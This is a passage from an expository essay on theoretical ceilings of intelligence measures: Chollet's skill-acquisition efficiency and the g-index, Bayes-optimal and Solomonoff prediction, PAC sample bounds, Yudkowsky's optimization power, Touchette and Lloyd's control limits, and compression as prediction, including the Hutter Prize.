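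Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) had to make many such choices in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* to turn Chollet's idea into a computable score, the g-index. They replaced program length with a comparison between diagrams of programs, and they counted computing power and training time as part of experience. Performance and the difference between the test and training tasks both range from 0 to 1, but they enter the formula through exponential functions, with constants of 12 and 10 that the researchers based on trends in their experiments.

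An ideal learner on the g-index sees one training example, performs perfectly on a task completely unlike that example, and has priors and experience that sum to 1. Its score is the square root of $e^{12} \times e^{10}$, or about 60,000. If the first exponent had been set to 14 instead of 12, the same learner would score about 163,000.

The g-index doesn't have a strict ceiling either. Its experience term is the logarithm of the training computation, in trillions of operations. A training run with less than one trillion operations therefore has negative experience, which could cancel the priors and make the denominator zero. Real AI training runs are far larger, so this has little practical importance, but it shows how easily the arithmetic of an efficiency score can remove a ceiling its designers presumably expected.

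### Efficient learning and high skill

A fast learner may stop improving early. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use chess to argue that people judge ability by human standards. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player ever, but computers play far better, and writing a program that does so isn't especially hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good only compared with other people. They still want AI researchers to aim for fast adaptation to new tasks, partly because adaptation speed is measurable.

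In Chollet's formula, the highest skill a learner can reach matters only in determining whether the learner meets a threshold set by the evaluator. Carlsen gets credit for how efficiently he learned chess if the threshold is grandmaster level, but he gets none if it is the level of the best chess programs, however quickly he became a grandmaster. Chollet gives a second version of the formula, for what he calls the optimal case, that instead uses the best skill the learner can reach.

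Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that learners don't improve at a constant rate. For example, one student might need 10 lessons to master 90% of a subject and 100 to master 95%, while another needs 30 and 40. The first student is the more efficient learner at a threshold of 90%, but the second is more efficient at 95%.

Chollet compares learners only at a fixed threshold, so his measure gives a definite answer in each case. It has no answer to which student is more intelligent overall. (Chen wrongly takes Chollet to assume unlimited data, but the objection doesn't depend on that.)

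Chen's other main objection is that children learn better than adults in many studies, so under Chollet's definition intelligence would decline with age. Adults know more than children, but in Chollet's formula this knowledge lowers their score.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* uses separate measures for how efficiently a system is currently learning and how often it succeeds across a range of environments. It separates them because a trained system that no longer learns scores zero on the first but may still do very well on the second.

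A limit on efficiency therefore does not limit skill. Two learners could both be as efficient as possible and get the same efficiency score, even if one had received a thousand times as much relevant data and could do far more as a result. Chollet wrote in 2019 that human efficiency need not be an upper bound, although he wrote in a later post that people are close to the optimum.

### Computation, time and energy

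Chollet's formula leaves out time and computation, so its ceiling applies even to a learner that spends a billion years trying every possible program. A real machine may lack the computing power to reach that ceiling.

Chollet lists several other kinds of efficiency that a measure could include:

- computation that the learner uses in training
- computation that the finished solution uses
- time
- energy
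- risk, where some mistakes are dangerous

Measures of how efficiently a system acquires new skills don't all have the same kind of ceiling. Any limit on learning per second, for example, has to come from physics and engineering, not from the logic of learning.

Energy efficiency has a known physical limit, at least under certain conditions. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure how many bits of information about its environment a learner acquires per joule. Their limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of memory releases a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, a learner can acquire at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat. A learner that used about 20 watts, as the human brain does, and turned all of it into heat could acquire up to 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Current hardware is so far below this rate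 that the limit has no practical effect yet.

The limit applies when the learner keeps reusing the same memory. If it has an endless supply of blank memory, and nobody counts the energy used to prepare it, the heat per bit can be arbitrarily close to zero and the limit disappears. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore insist on counting that energy.

They also use a limit that doesn't depend on energy. In a single episode of learning, a learner can't gain more information about its environment than its data contain.

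## What is the least data from which any learner could learn?

What a learner can conclude from its data depends partly on its prior, the probabilities it assigned to different possibilities before seeing the data. A learner is Bayes-optimal if no other learner with the same data can perform better on average under a given prior. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how well a Bayes-optimal learner does.

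### The best learner for a given prior

A Bayes-optimal learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. The player in the coin game did this with two hypotheses, fair coins and trick coins.

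To see why nothing does better, suppose we draw a huge number of problems from the prior and sort them into piles by the data they produced. The learner can't tell the problems in a pile apart, so it has to treat them alike. Its updated probabilities match the proportions of the hypotheses in that pile, so it can work out which answer does best there on average. Another learner could answer differently in some piles, but it can't do better on average in any of them, so it can't do better overall.

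The best answer depends on how we count errors. If the learner estimates a number and we square its errors, the best answer is the pile's average. If it has to say 0 or 1 and we count only whether it is right, the best answer is the one with more than half of the probability.

Following only the most probable hypothesis can lead to more mistakes than weighing all the hypotheses by their probabilities, as the Bayes-optimal learner does. Suppose one hypothesis with a probability of 40% predicts 1, and two others with 30% each predict 0. Following the first is wrong 60% of the time, while weighing all three is wrong 40% of the time. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, also studied a learner that follows a hypothesis chosen at random according to the current probabilities. It makes at most twice as many mistakes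 as the Bayes-optimal learner, and in this example it is wrong 48% of the time.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with some fixed probability, its bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The learner starts with a uniform prior, under which the bias is as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.5 and 0.6. After k heads in n tosses, its best estimate of the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. Seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or about 67%.

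We can derive the rule by throwing points at random onto a line of length 1. The first point is a marker, and its distance from the left end is the coin's bias. Each toss is another throw, which counts as heads if it lands left of the marker. After n tosses, n + 1 points divide the line into n + 2 gaps. The learner knows only how many throws landed on each side of the marker, and given only that information, the next throw is equally likely to land in any gap. If k throws landed left of the marker, then k + 1 of the gaps are on that side.

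The same number is also the best estimate of the bias itself. After k heads, the remaining uncertainty about the bias (its variance) is (k + 1)(n − k + 1)/((n + 2)²(n + 3)). Before the tosses, every k from 0 to n is equally likely, and averaging over them gives the lowest average squared error that any learner can achieve:

$$\frac{1}{6(n+2)}$$

| Tosses | Lowest average squared error | Its square root | Best success rate in predicting the next toss |
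|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 1 | 1/18 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 10 | 1/72 | 0.12 | 73% |
| 100 | 1/612 | 0.04 | 75% |

A learner can lower these errors with more data but not with more intelligence. The first toss removes a third of the average squared error, and the 101st removes about 1% of what is left. Any learner needs at least 1,665 tosses to bring the root-mean-square error down to 0.01. The success rate never rises above 75%, because the coin is random and even someone who knew its bias would often guess wrong.

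The obvious estimate of the bias is the fraction of tosses that landed heads, k/n, and its average squared error is 1/(6n). Someone who uses it needs just two more tosses to do as well as the best possible learner.

The Bayes-optimal estimate is best only on average, so another method can be more accurate for a particular coin. If the coin has two heads, the fraction of tosses that landed heads is exactly right after one toss, while the Bayes-optimal estimate is still 11/12 after ten.

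### Learning without knowing the kind of source

The learner in this example knew it was dealing with a coin. Around 1960, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor for bit sequences that assumes only that some program generates the sequence, possibly using random coin tosses. Its hypotheses are all such programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

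Solomonoff proved a limit on this predictor's errors, measured at each step as the squared difference between its probability for the next bit and the true probability. Over an unlimited number of steps, the expected total is at most (ln 2)/2 times the complexity of the source in bits, or about 347 for a 1,000-bit source. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) adds a constant that depends on the predictor's exact definition.

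Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives a general version of the proof. For a source with a complexity of K bits, it runs as follows:

1. The predictor's probability for any sequence is a weighted sum over all programs, so it is at least 2^−K times the probability that the true source gives to that sequence.
2. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the predictor's can therefore never exceed K ln 2.
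3. Whenever the predictor's probability for the next bit is wrong, this logarithm grows on average by at least twice the squared difference.
4. The squared differences can therefore add up to at most half of K ln 2.

For a 1,000-bit source, the predictor's expected number of errors larger than 0.1 is at most about 34,700, however long the sequence continues. But those errors can come arbitrarily late. A source might print a trillion zeros before it does anything else, and no learner could tell from the zeros what comes next.

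If the sequence involves no chance, the predictor guesses the wrong bit at most K times, because each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. Hutter shows that this kind of bound is the best possible in general. For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely sequences, each beginning with a different combination of ten bits. A Bayes-optimal learner makes at most ten mistakes, and any learner gets all of the first ten bits wrong on one of the sequences. The Bayes-optimal learner averages five mistakes over all the sequences.

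The guarantee is weaker when only some of the bits matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but the sequence includes the films, and whatever generates them can be extremely complex, which makes Solomonoff's bound very large. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squared errors on the answers alone still have a finite total that depends on the complexity of the rule and a limit on its running time. The total of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly, even if the correct answer is always the same.

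### The worst case

An average under a prior is of little use to someone who doesn't trust the prior. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, requires a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. The learner sees random examples with correct yes/no labels and knows only that the true rule belongs to a certain class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This must hold whichever rule in the class is true and whatever distribution the examples come from.

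The number of examples a learner needs depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, of the class of rules it chooses from. This is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules that accept every number above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of 1,000 measurements with a cut-off has a VC dimension of 1,001.

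Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two earlier results into a lower bound on the number of examples, for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100:

$$\max\left\{\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon},\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right\}$$

For the rules with 1,000 measurements, when ε and δ are both 0.01, the first term is 3,125 and the second is about 456, so no learner can give the guarantee with fewer than 3,125 examples.

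The first term comes from a situation designed to be difficult, in which the class can label d cases in every possible way. One case is common, and the others are rare, together coming up a fraction 8ε of the time. Knowing the label of one rare case doesn't help predict the others. A learner that has seen only half of the rare cases must guess the rest, which come up 4ε of the time, and if it gets half of those wrong, its error rate is 2ε. Most examples show only the common case, so seeing half of the rare ones takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) derives a bound of the same form from the information the examples carry, and the part that depends on δ holds even if the examples are quantum states.

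Hanneke also found a learner that needs at most a constant multiple of this minimum. It fits many rules to overlapping parts of the data and takes a vote among them. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), a learner that must choose one rule from the class can need more examples, by a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks.

The VC bound applies to the hardest problem in the class, and a given problem may be much easier. Suppose a learner has good reason to think that only 1,024 of the rules with 1,000 measurements are plausible, and that they are equally likely. Haussler and colleagues prove that a Bayes-optimal learner's expected number of mistakes is at most half the number of bits it learns from the labels. Here the labels can provide at most 10 bits, enough to identify one rule among 1,024, so the learner makes at most five mistakes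 on average, however many cases it judges. But when the weights point in a random direction and the cut-off is zero, Haussler and colleagues report that the average error is within a constant factor of their worst-case bounds.

Some classes, such as the class of all rules that a computer can follow, have an infinite VC dimension, so no single number of examples is enough to learn every rule in the class. Solomonoff's bound still holds because it is weaker. It gives a separate limit for each source, and the limit grows with the source's complexity.

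### Choosing which questions to ask

A learner that chooses its own experiments can often learn from much less data. For example, it can find a safe's code among 1,024 possibilities with ten questions if each one halves the number of remaining codes. An agent that asks about one code at a time needs about 512 questions on average.

The difference comes from how much each answer tells the agent. If "yes" has probability p, an answer carries on average

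$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is exactly 1 when p is 1/2, about 0.81 when p is 1/4, and only about 0.011 when p is 1/1,024, as in the first question about a single code. A lucky "yes" to that question would supply all ten bits at once, but it happens once in 1,024 tries. As Haussler and colleagues point out, one yes/no label can't carry more than one bit on average. The code contains ten bits, so no way of asking yes/no questions can find it in fewer than ten on average.

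The limit depends on the kind of question. An answer with ten possible values can carry up to log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits. Three such answers can distinguish only 1,000 codes, so the agent needs at least four to be sure of the right one. If a random tenth of the yes/no answers are false, each carries at most about 0.53 bits, and the agent needs at least 19 to be nearly certain. If the safe's owner will say only whether a particular code is correct, even a perfect agent needs about 512 questions on average.

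Choosing its own examples helps a learner most when each answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a cut-off lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and the learner can ask whether any given point is above it. Ten well-chosen points narrow the cut-off down to an interval of length 1/1,024. A learner given random points needs about 2,046 to narrow it down as far on average.

In other classes, the gain is limited. Valiant's original model also lets the learner ask about cases it chooses. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that the learner still needs at least (d − 1)/9 examples and questions in total, or 112 when d is 1,001. Like the argument about the safe, the proof counts possible answers. M yes/no answers can form at most 2^M sequences, too few to tell apart all the rules in a class whose VC dimension is much larger than M.

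### What a better prior is worth

All the averages above assume that the learner's prior matches how the problems arise. Suppose a mint makes coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. One learner knows this, and another has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Before any tosses, both estimate 0.5, and their average squared error is 1/300. The informed learner's average error can only fall from there, but the other learner's rises at first because it gives chance results too much weight. Its average squared error is about 1/58 after ten tosses and takes 70 tosses to return to 1/300.

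Each learner makes the best possible use of its data given its prior, so the gap comes from their priors rather than from how well they reason. The narrower prior is not always better. If the coin actually has a bias of 0.9, the informed learner will never estimate more than 0.6, because its prior gives no probability to anything higher. Haussler and colleagues add a penalty to their bounds for the distance between the learner's prior and the true one, and the expected number of mistakes is lowest when the two are the same.

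With some priors, a learner can't learn anything about new cases from data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to say what 0 gives. If the prior makes all possible functions equally likely, the 19^16 functions that fit the data are split evenly among the 19 possible answers, so no learner can do better than chance, though most people would say 0. The paper argues that a learner can't work out which prior to use from experience alone, because learning that would itself require a prior.

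They also work out how much better one predictor can do than another because of what it knows. They give Solomonoff's predictor access to everything already available, such as stored files and a copy of the web. Apart from a constant, another program's advantage is then at most the additional information its code contains about the data. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write that program this year because the results don't exist yet.

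A bad prior can do more damage when the learner chooses its own data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that an unlucky prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, an agent that is sure a certain door leads to disaster will never open it and so will never see the evidence that would change its mind.

### Data and computation

These limits don't account for how much computation learning requires. A Bayes-optimal learner immediately draws every conclusion its data support. If it learns that a 600-digit number is the product of two primes, it needs no more data to identify the primes, although a real machine might need a vast amount of computation to find them.

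No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and any program that makes predictions will do badly on a sequence that always continues with the bit to which it gives a lower probability. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that a second program, which confidently predicts the opposite, can do better on that sequence by an unlimited amount in about the same computing time. The first program could add the second to its list of hypotheses, but it would then run more slowly, and another sequence could defeat the new version in the same way. A real learner therefore has to trade data against computing time, and it may need far more data than the minimum.

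Computation can replace data only when the answer follows from what the learner already has. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. But he could not have worked out what modern telescopes would observe.

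## How far can an agent steer the world towards what it prefers?

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power has an upper bound in any world with finitely many possible outcomes. This bound depends on the outcomes and on which of them the agent prefers, so it can rise without the agent becoming more capable.

### Calculating optimization power

In the simplest case, where all outcomes count equally, the method in *Measuring Optimization Power* has four steps:

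1. Rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes, N.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the result.

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{N}$$

Suppose someone looking for a flat ranks the eight on offer. Getting the best one is worth 3 bits, the second-best 2 bits, the fourth-best 1 bit and the worst 0 bits.

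In the safe puzzle, the outcomes are the 1,024 codes that the agent could enter in its single attempt. Only one opens the door, so success scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, which is the most any agent can score in this puzzle. The other codes are all equally bad, so every outcome is at least as good as a failure, and a failure scores 0 bits.

In general, the score can't be higher than log₂ N, because the count always includes the outcome that happened, so the fraction is at least 1/N. An agent can reach this ceiling only if it has a single favourite outcome. If k outcomes tie for first place, the ceiling is log₂ (N/k).

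The score depends only on how the agent ranks the outcomes. If there are no ties, the second-best outcome scores 1 bit less than the best, whether it is almost as good or a disaster. For agents that put numbers on their preferences, Yudkowsky suggests instead measuring the fraction of possible plans whose expected value is at least as high as that of the agent's plan.

### More outcomes, more bits

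Suppose the room with the safe also has a lamp. There are now 2,048 outcomes, because the lamp can be on or off with each code. If the agent doesn't care about the lamp, two outcomes tie for first place and opening the safe is still worth 10 bits. If it prefers the lamp on, opening the safe and switching on the lamp is worth 11 bits. A hundred such lamps would raise the ceiling to 110 bits, even though anyone can flick a switch. Similarly, someone who reads the code from a note gets more bits if the safe has more possible codes.

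In some worlds, there is no upper limit on the number of bits an agent can score. If an agent wants to stop a trolley exactly halfway along a one-metre track, stopping within 5 centimetres of the middle is a one-in-ten result, worth about 3.3 bits, and stopping within half a millimetre is a one-in-a-thousand result, worth about 10. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds another 3.3 bits, without end unless there is a smallest distance between two positions.

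Even a highly capable agent may also be unable to reach the ceiling. A gambler who wants a fair 37-pocket roulette wheel to stop at 17 scores 5.2 bits when it does, but no gambler can make that happen more than once in 37 spins on average.

An agent can get a high score without doing anything difficult. If the goal is a file of exactly a million zeros, a program that prints it hits one target among 2^1,000,000 possible files and scores a million bits. A program that writes a good novel of the same length scores less, because many other files would have been just as good. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score mostly reflects the size of the problem and ignores how many attempts the agent needed. Another pointed out that finding the top of a single smooth hill can score the same as finding the highest of many peaks, even though the second seems harder.

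Yudkowsky answers that how impressive a solution looks to people is a separate and more complicated quantity. When people can see a short program that solves a whole class of problems, they give all the solutions together no more credit than they give for writing the program. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, but Deep Blue had to search for good moves in every game.

### What an agent gains by looking first

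An agent usually has to observe the world before it can steer the world towards what it prefers. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved a limit on how much observation helps. They measured control by how much it reduces entropy, the uncertainty about a system's state. Each bit of information a controller observes about the system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without observing.

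Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), state the conditions more exactly. The limit is

$$H(X) - H(X') \;\leq\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A)$$

where:

- $X$ is the system's state before the controller acts, and $X'$ is its state afterwards.
- $H$ is entropy, so the left side is the number of bits of uncertainty that the controller removes.
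- $A$ is the controller's action, and $I(X;A)$ is the number of bits that the action reveals about the starting state. It is zero if the controller doesn't look.
- $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most entropy that any controller could remove without looking, with the same available actions and whatever starting probabilities suit it best.

For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make either position more likely, so it removes no entropy. If it looks first and flips the switch only when it is down, the switch always ends in the up position, and the controller has observed one bit and removed one bit. If its sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, it observes about 0.53 bits and removes the same amount. A controller that could push the switch up from either position wouldn't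 need to look.

*Proof Explained*, a post on the theorem, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Sort the cases by the action that the controller takes. Knowing the action removes I(X;A) bits of uncertainty about the starting state, so the average entropy within a group is H(X) − I(X;A).
2. Within a group, the controller does the same thing every time, just as a blind controller would. It can therefore remove at most ΔH_blind.
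3. The average entropy within the groups is now at least H(X) − I(X;A) − ΔH_blind.
4. Putting the groups back together can't lower the entropy, so H(X') is at least this large too.

Each group has its own starting probabilities, so ΔH_blind has to allow for all of them. The theorem would be false if it compared the controller only with a blind one facing the same uncertainty. *Proof Explained* uses a game in which a computer holds a string of five bits. If the player enters the same string, the computer prints 00000, and otherwise it prints one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the player knows that the string is one of two, each equally likely. A player who sees which one it is observes one bit and removes one bit of entropy, because the computer then always prints 00000. The best blind player guesses wrong half the time and adds about 2.5 bits of entropy. Observing one bit therefore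 makes a difference of about 3.5 bits, but the theorem still holds, because a blind player who started out certain of the string would add no entropy.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem also limits how well a controller can hold a system steady. If every available action at least doubles the range of positions a chaotic system might be in, the controller needs at least one bit of observation per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

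The amount of entropy a controller removes doesn't depend on its preferences. A controller that always leaves the switch in the wrong position removes as much as one that always leaves it in the right position. So we can't assume that one observed bit adds at most one bit of optimization power, and in the safe puzzle it can add 5. With nine questions, the agent opens the safe half the time and averages 5 bits. With a tenth question, it always opens the safe and scores 10 bits.

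### One observed bit can unlock many

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, asked whether observing one bit could ever give an agent more than one extra bit of optimization. He measured optimization by how many different goals an agent could achieve on request. For instance, an agent that can reliably produce whichever of 1,024 outcomes someone asks for has 10 bits of optimization.

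*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) explains that one observed bit can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization. The counterexamples work like locks: an action has its full effect only if part of it matches something the agent could have observed.

Suppose 1,000 lamps are each on or off at random. An agent can set all of them with one message, but the message has to begin with a secret bit, and if that bit is wrong the lamps don't change. An agent that can't see the secret bit succeeds half the time, which gives it about 500 bits on Wentworth's measure. An agent that can see the bit always succeeds and gets 1,000. With more lamps, seeing that one bit would make a bigger difference.

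This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Their comparison includes a blind controller that starts out knowing the secret bit and could set all 1,000 lamps without looking, so the theorem allows a very large gain here.

Wentworth also showed that an agent can't apply more bits of optimization to distant events than it applies to its own output. Suppose its only influence on the world is a 100-bit message. A random message has a 2^−100 chance of matching the agent's, so any outcome the agent's message is certain to cause has at least that chance of happening after a random message. The agent therefore can't apply more than 100 bits of optimization relative to random messages, even if its message sets off events that transform the planet.

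### Outcomes, preferences and baselines

Opening the safe is worth 10 bits only if each code counts as a separate outcome. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", and they count equally, opening it is worth 1 bit. Yudkowsky's more general version handles this by weighting each outcome by how likely it would be if nobody were trying to bring anything about. "Open" would then have a weight of 1/1,024 and be worth 10 bits again. But for most real events, nobody knows these weights.

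It isn't obvious what to leave out of the baseline, the imagined world without the agent. A ball that rolls to the lowest of 1,000 positions in a bowl scores about 10 bits if the positions are weighted equally, but almost none if the weights account for gravity. If a locksmith would have opened the safe anyway with probability 1/2, the agent scores 1 bit for opening it when the baseline includes the locksmith and 10 bits when it doesn't. The 100-bit limit on the message also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is silence, the message's effects might have had zero probability, which would make the score infinite.

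An agent's maximum score depends on its preferences as well as the baseline. If 1,024 outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, an agent that likes 512 of them equally and the rest less can never score more than 1 bit. An agent with the same abilities that prefers one outcome to all the others could score 10 bits. This makes it hard to compare agents that want different things.

If we choose an agent's preferences after seeing the result, any result can look like successful steering. Thirty coin tosses produce one of about a billion sequences, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have scored 30 bits. Yudkowsky's test is whether attributing a goal to the agent shortens the total description of what happened. It doesn't for the coin tosses, because specifying the desired sequence takes as many bits as recording the tosses. But "it wants safes open" is a short description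 that could help predict what happens at hundreds of safes.

A single result is also weak evidence of ability, since a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opening the safe and scoring the full 10 bits. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that a 10-bit result can be evidence that no optimizer was present, if any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits.

Claude Shannon's theory gave information a standard unit, the bit, that works in many settings. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) asks whether optimization could have one too and compares several proposed measures. Yudkowsky's formula uses bits, but two people can still get different values for the same event if they choose different outcomes or baselines.

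### Dividing by resources

Another reader objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied in a post the next day that intelligence also requires efficiency, so we should divide optimization power by the resources used. Natural selection did a lot of optimization to produce bees and beavers, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of failed experiments. He wanted a measure by which human engineers would count as more intelligent than natural selection.

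This is a ratio, as in Chollet's definition, and its ceiling needs a separate argument. The safe limits the numerator to 10 bits but doesn't limit how small the denominator can be. If every attempt takes at least one computer operation, the ratio can't exceed 10 bits per operation. If the resource is time and an attempt can be as quick as we like, the ratio has no ceiling unless physics sets one. Chollet's ratio has a ceiling in many cases because a learner's information has to come from somewhere, but no similar argument gives a minimum time for opening a safe.

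The ratio can also favour agents with easy goals. Suppose an agent tries options at random until it finds one that is good enough. Finding an option in the best half takes two tries on average, or 0.5 bits per try. Finding one in the best 1/1,024 of options takes 1,024 tries on average, or about 0.01 bits per try. The agent uses the same method in both cases, but it looks about 50 times as efficient with the easier goal.

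Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by resources was crude. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are equal. But he thought the second might well be better designed. He would accept an incomplete ranking, in which one mind beats another if it does better with the same resources. Such a ranking can't always compare a mind that uses more memory with one that uses more time.

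Energy sets the clearest physical limit on steering. Forcing a switch from an unknown position into a known one moves at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, for example into waste heat. Yudkowsky remarks that this is worthwhile only because agents care about the switch and not the heat. Landauer's principle sets the same limit on bits removed per joule of heat as on bits learned.

But this limit applies to all the energy involved, including energy the agent doesn't supply. The agent that sends the right message to the 1,000 lamps may use very little energy itself, while a power station supplies the rest. The agent's optimization per joule depends on whether we count the power station as one of its resources.

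## Where does better prediction or compression stop?

The last of the four definitions measures only prediction or compression, not steering. Fewer bits are better, so the limit on intelligence is the lowest achievable number of bits. The source of the data determines that minimum, although it may be higher for a system with limited computing power.

### Why predicting and compressing are the same task

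If a predictor gives a symbol probability p, encoding the symbol takes −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1 takes 0 bits. An encoded message is therefore short when the predictor gave high probabilities to the symbols that occurred.

Most of these code lengths are fractions of a bit, but arithmetic coding can combine them. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we want to encode heads, heads, tails. We start with the numbers from 0 to 1, and at each toss we keep the lowest 90% of the current range for heads or the highest 10% for tails. The first two heads leave the numbers from 0 to 0.81, and tails leaves those from 0.729 to 0.81. The bits 11000 are enough to identify this range, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.75 and 0.78125. A receiver with the same predictor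 can repeat the steps and recover the tosses. The three code lengths add up to 3.6 bits, and the message takes 5. The overhead stays below two bits for a message of any length, so it hardly matters for long ones.

Compressors can also make predictions. If a compressor turns a file into L bits, we can treat the file as having probability 2^−L. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used the file compressor gzip this way to fill in the missing halves of photographs. They measured how much each possible next byte would lengthen the compressed file and favoured the bytes that lengthened it least. The method works with any compressor, though the results with gzip were very noisy.

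### The part that nobody can improve

Suppose symbol i has a true probability $p_i$ and a predictor gives it probability $q_i$. The predictor's average cost per symbol splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{1}{q_i} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{1}{p_i}}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}}_{\text{gap}}$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the predictor. The gap does, but it can't be negative. The natural logarithm of any number x is at most x − 1, so

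$$-\ln 2 \times \text{gap} \;=\; \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\leq\; \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right) \;=\; \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i \;=\; 0$$

The gap is zero only when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. A better predictor can shrink the gap but can't touch the entropy.

For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the costs are:

| Predicted chance of heads | Bits per toss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
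| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 80% | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.208 |

A million tosses therefore need about 469,000 bits on average, and no predictor can lower that average. Some records need fewer bits (a million heads in a row would need about 152,000). Reaching the minimum average takes very little intelligence, since there is only one number to learn.

Sending the safe's code takes at least 10 bits on average. We could give one favourite code a 1-bit message, but the other 1,023 codes would then share the remaining half of the probability and need about 11 bits each, which would raise the average to almost 11. Each well-chosen question lowers the minimum by one bit, so after three questions it is 7 bits.

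The average loss in the first formula is also what developers minimise when they first train a language model to predict text. They average it over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If some program can simulate the source, the total gap for Solomonoff's predictor is at most the source's complexity in bits, so the gap per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

### Does compression measure intelligence?

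Hutter started a compression contest, the Hutter Prize, in 2006. Entrants now try to shrink a fixed one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia, as described in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. To do this, a program has to find regularities in the text, and the contest's premise is that a program that finds more of them is smarter.

The Hutter Prize also counts the size of the decompression program, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside the program. The program can use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours on the test machine, without a graphics processor. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and a 3% improvement earns 3% of €500,000. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reached 110,793,128 bytes, about 5% less than the 2019 baseline.

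Nobody can tell how much further the file could be compressed. Without the time limit, the floor would be roughly the file's Kolmogorov complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that no formal system of mathematics can prove that a particular string's complexity is above a certain limit, which depends on the system. That limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, and the record file has 886 million. With the time limit, someone could in principle find the floor by running every shorter program for 50 hours, but there are far too many to try.

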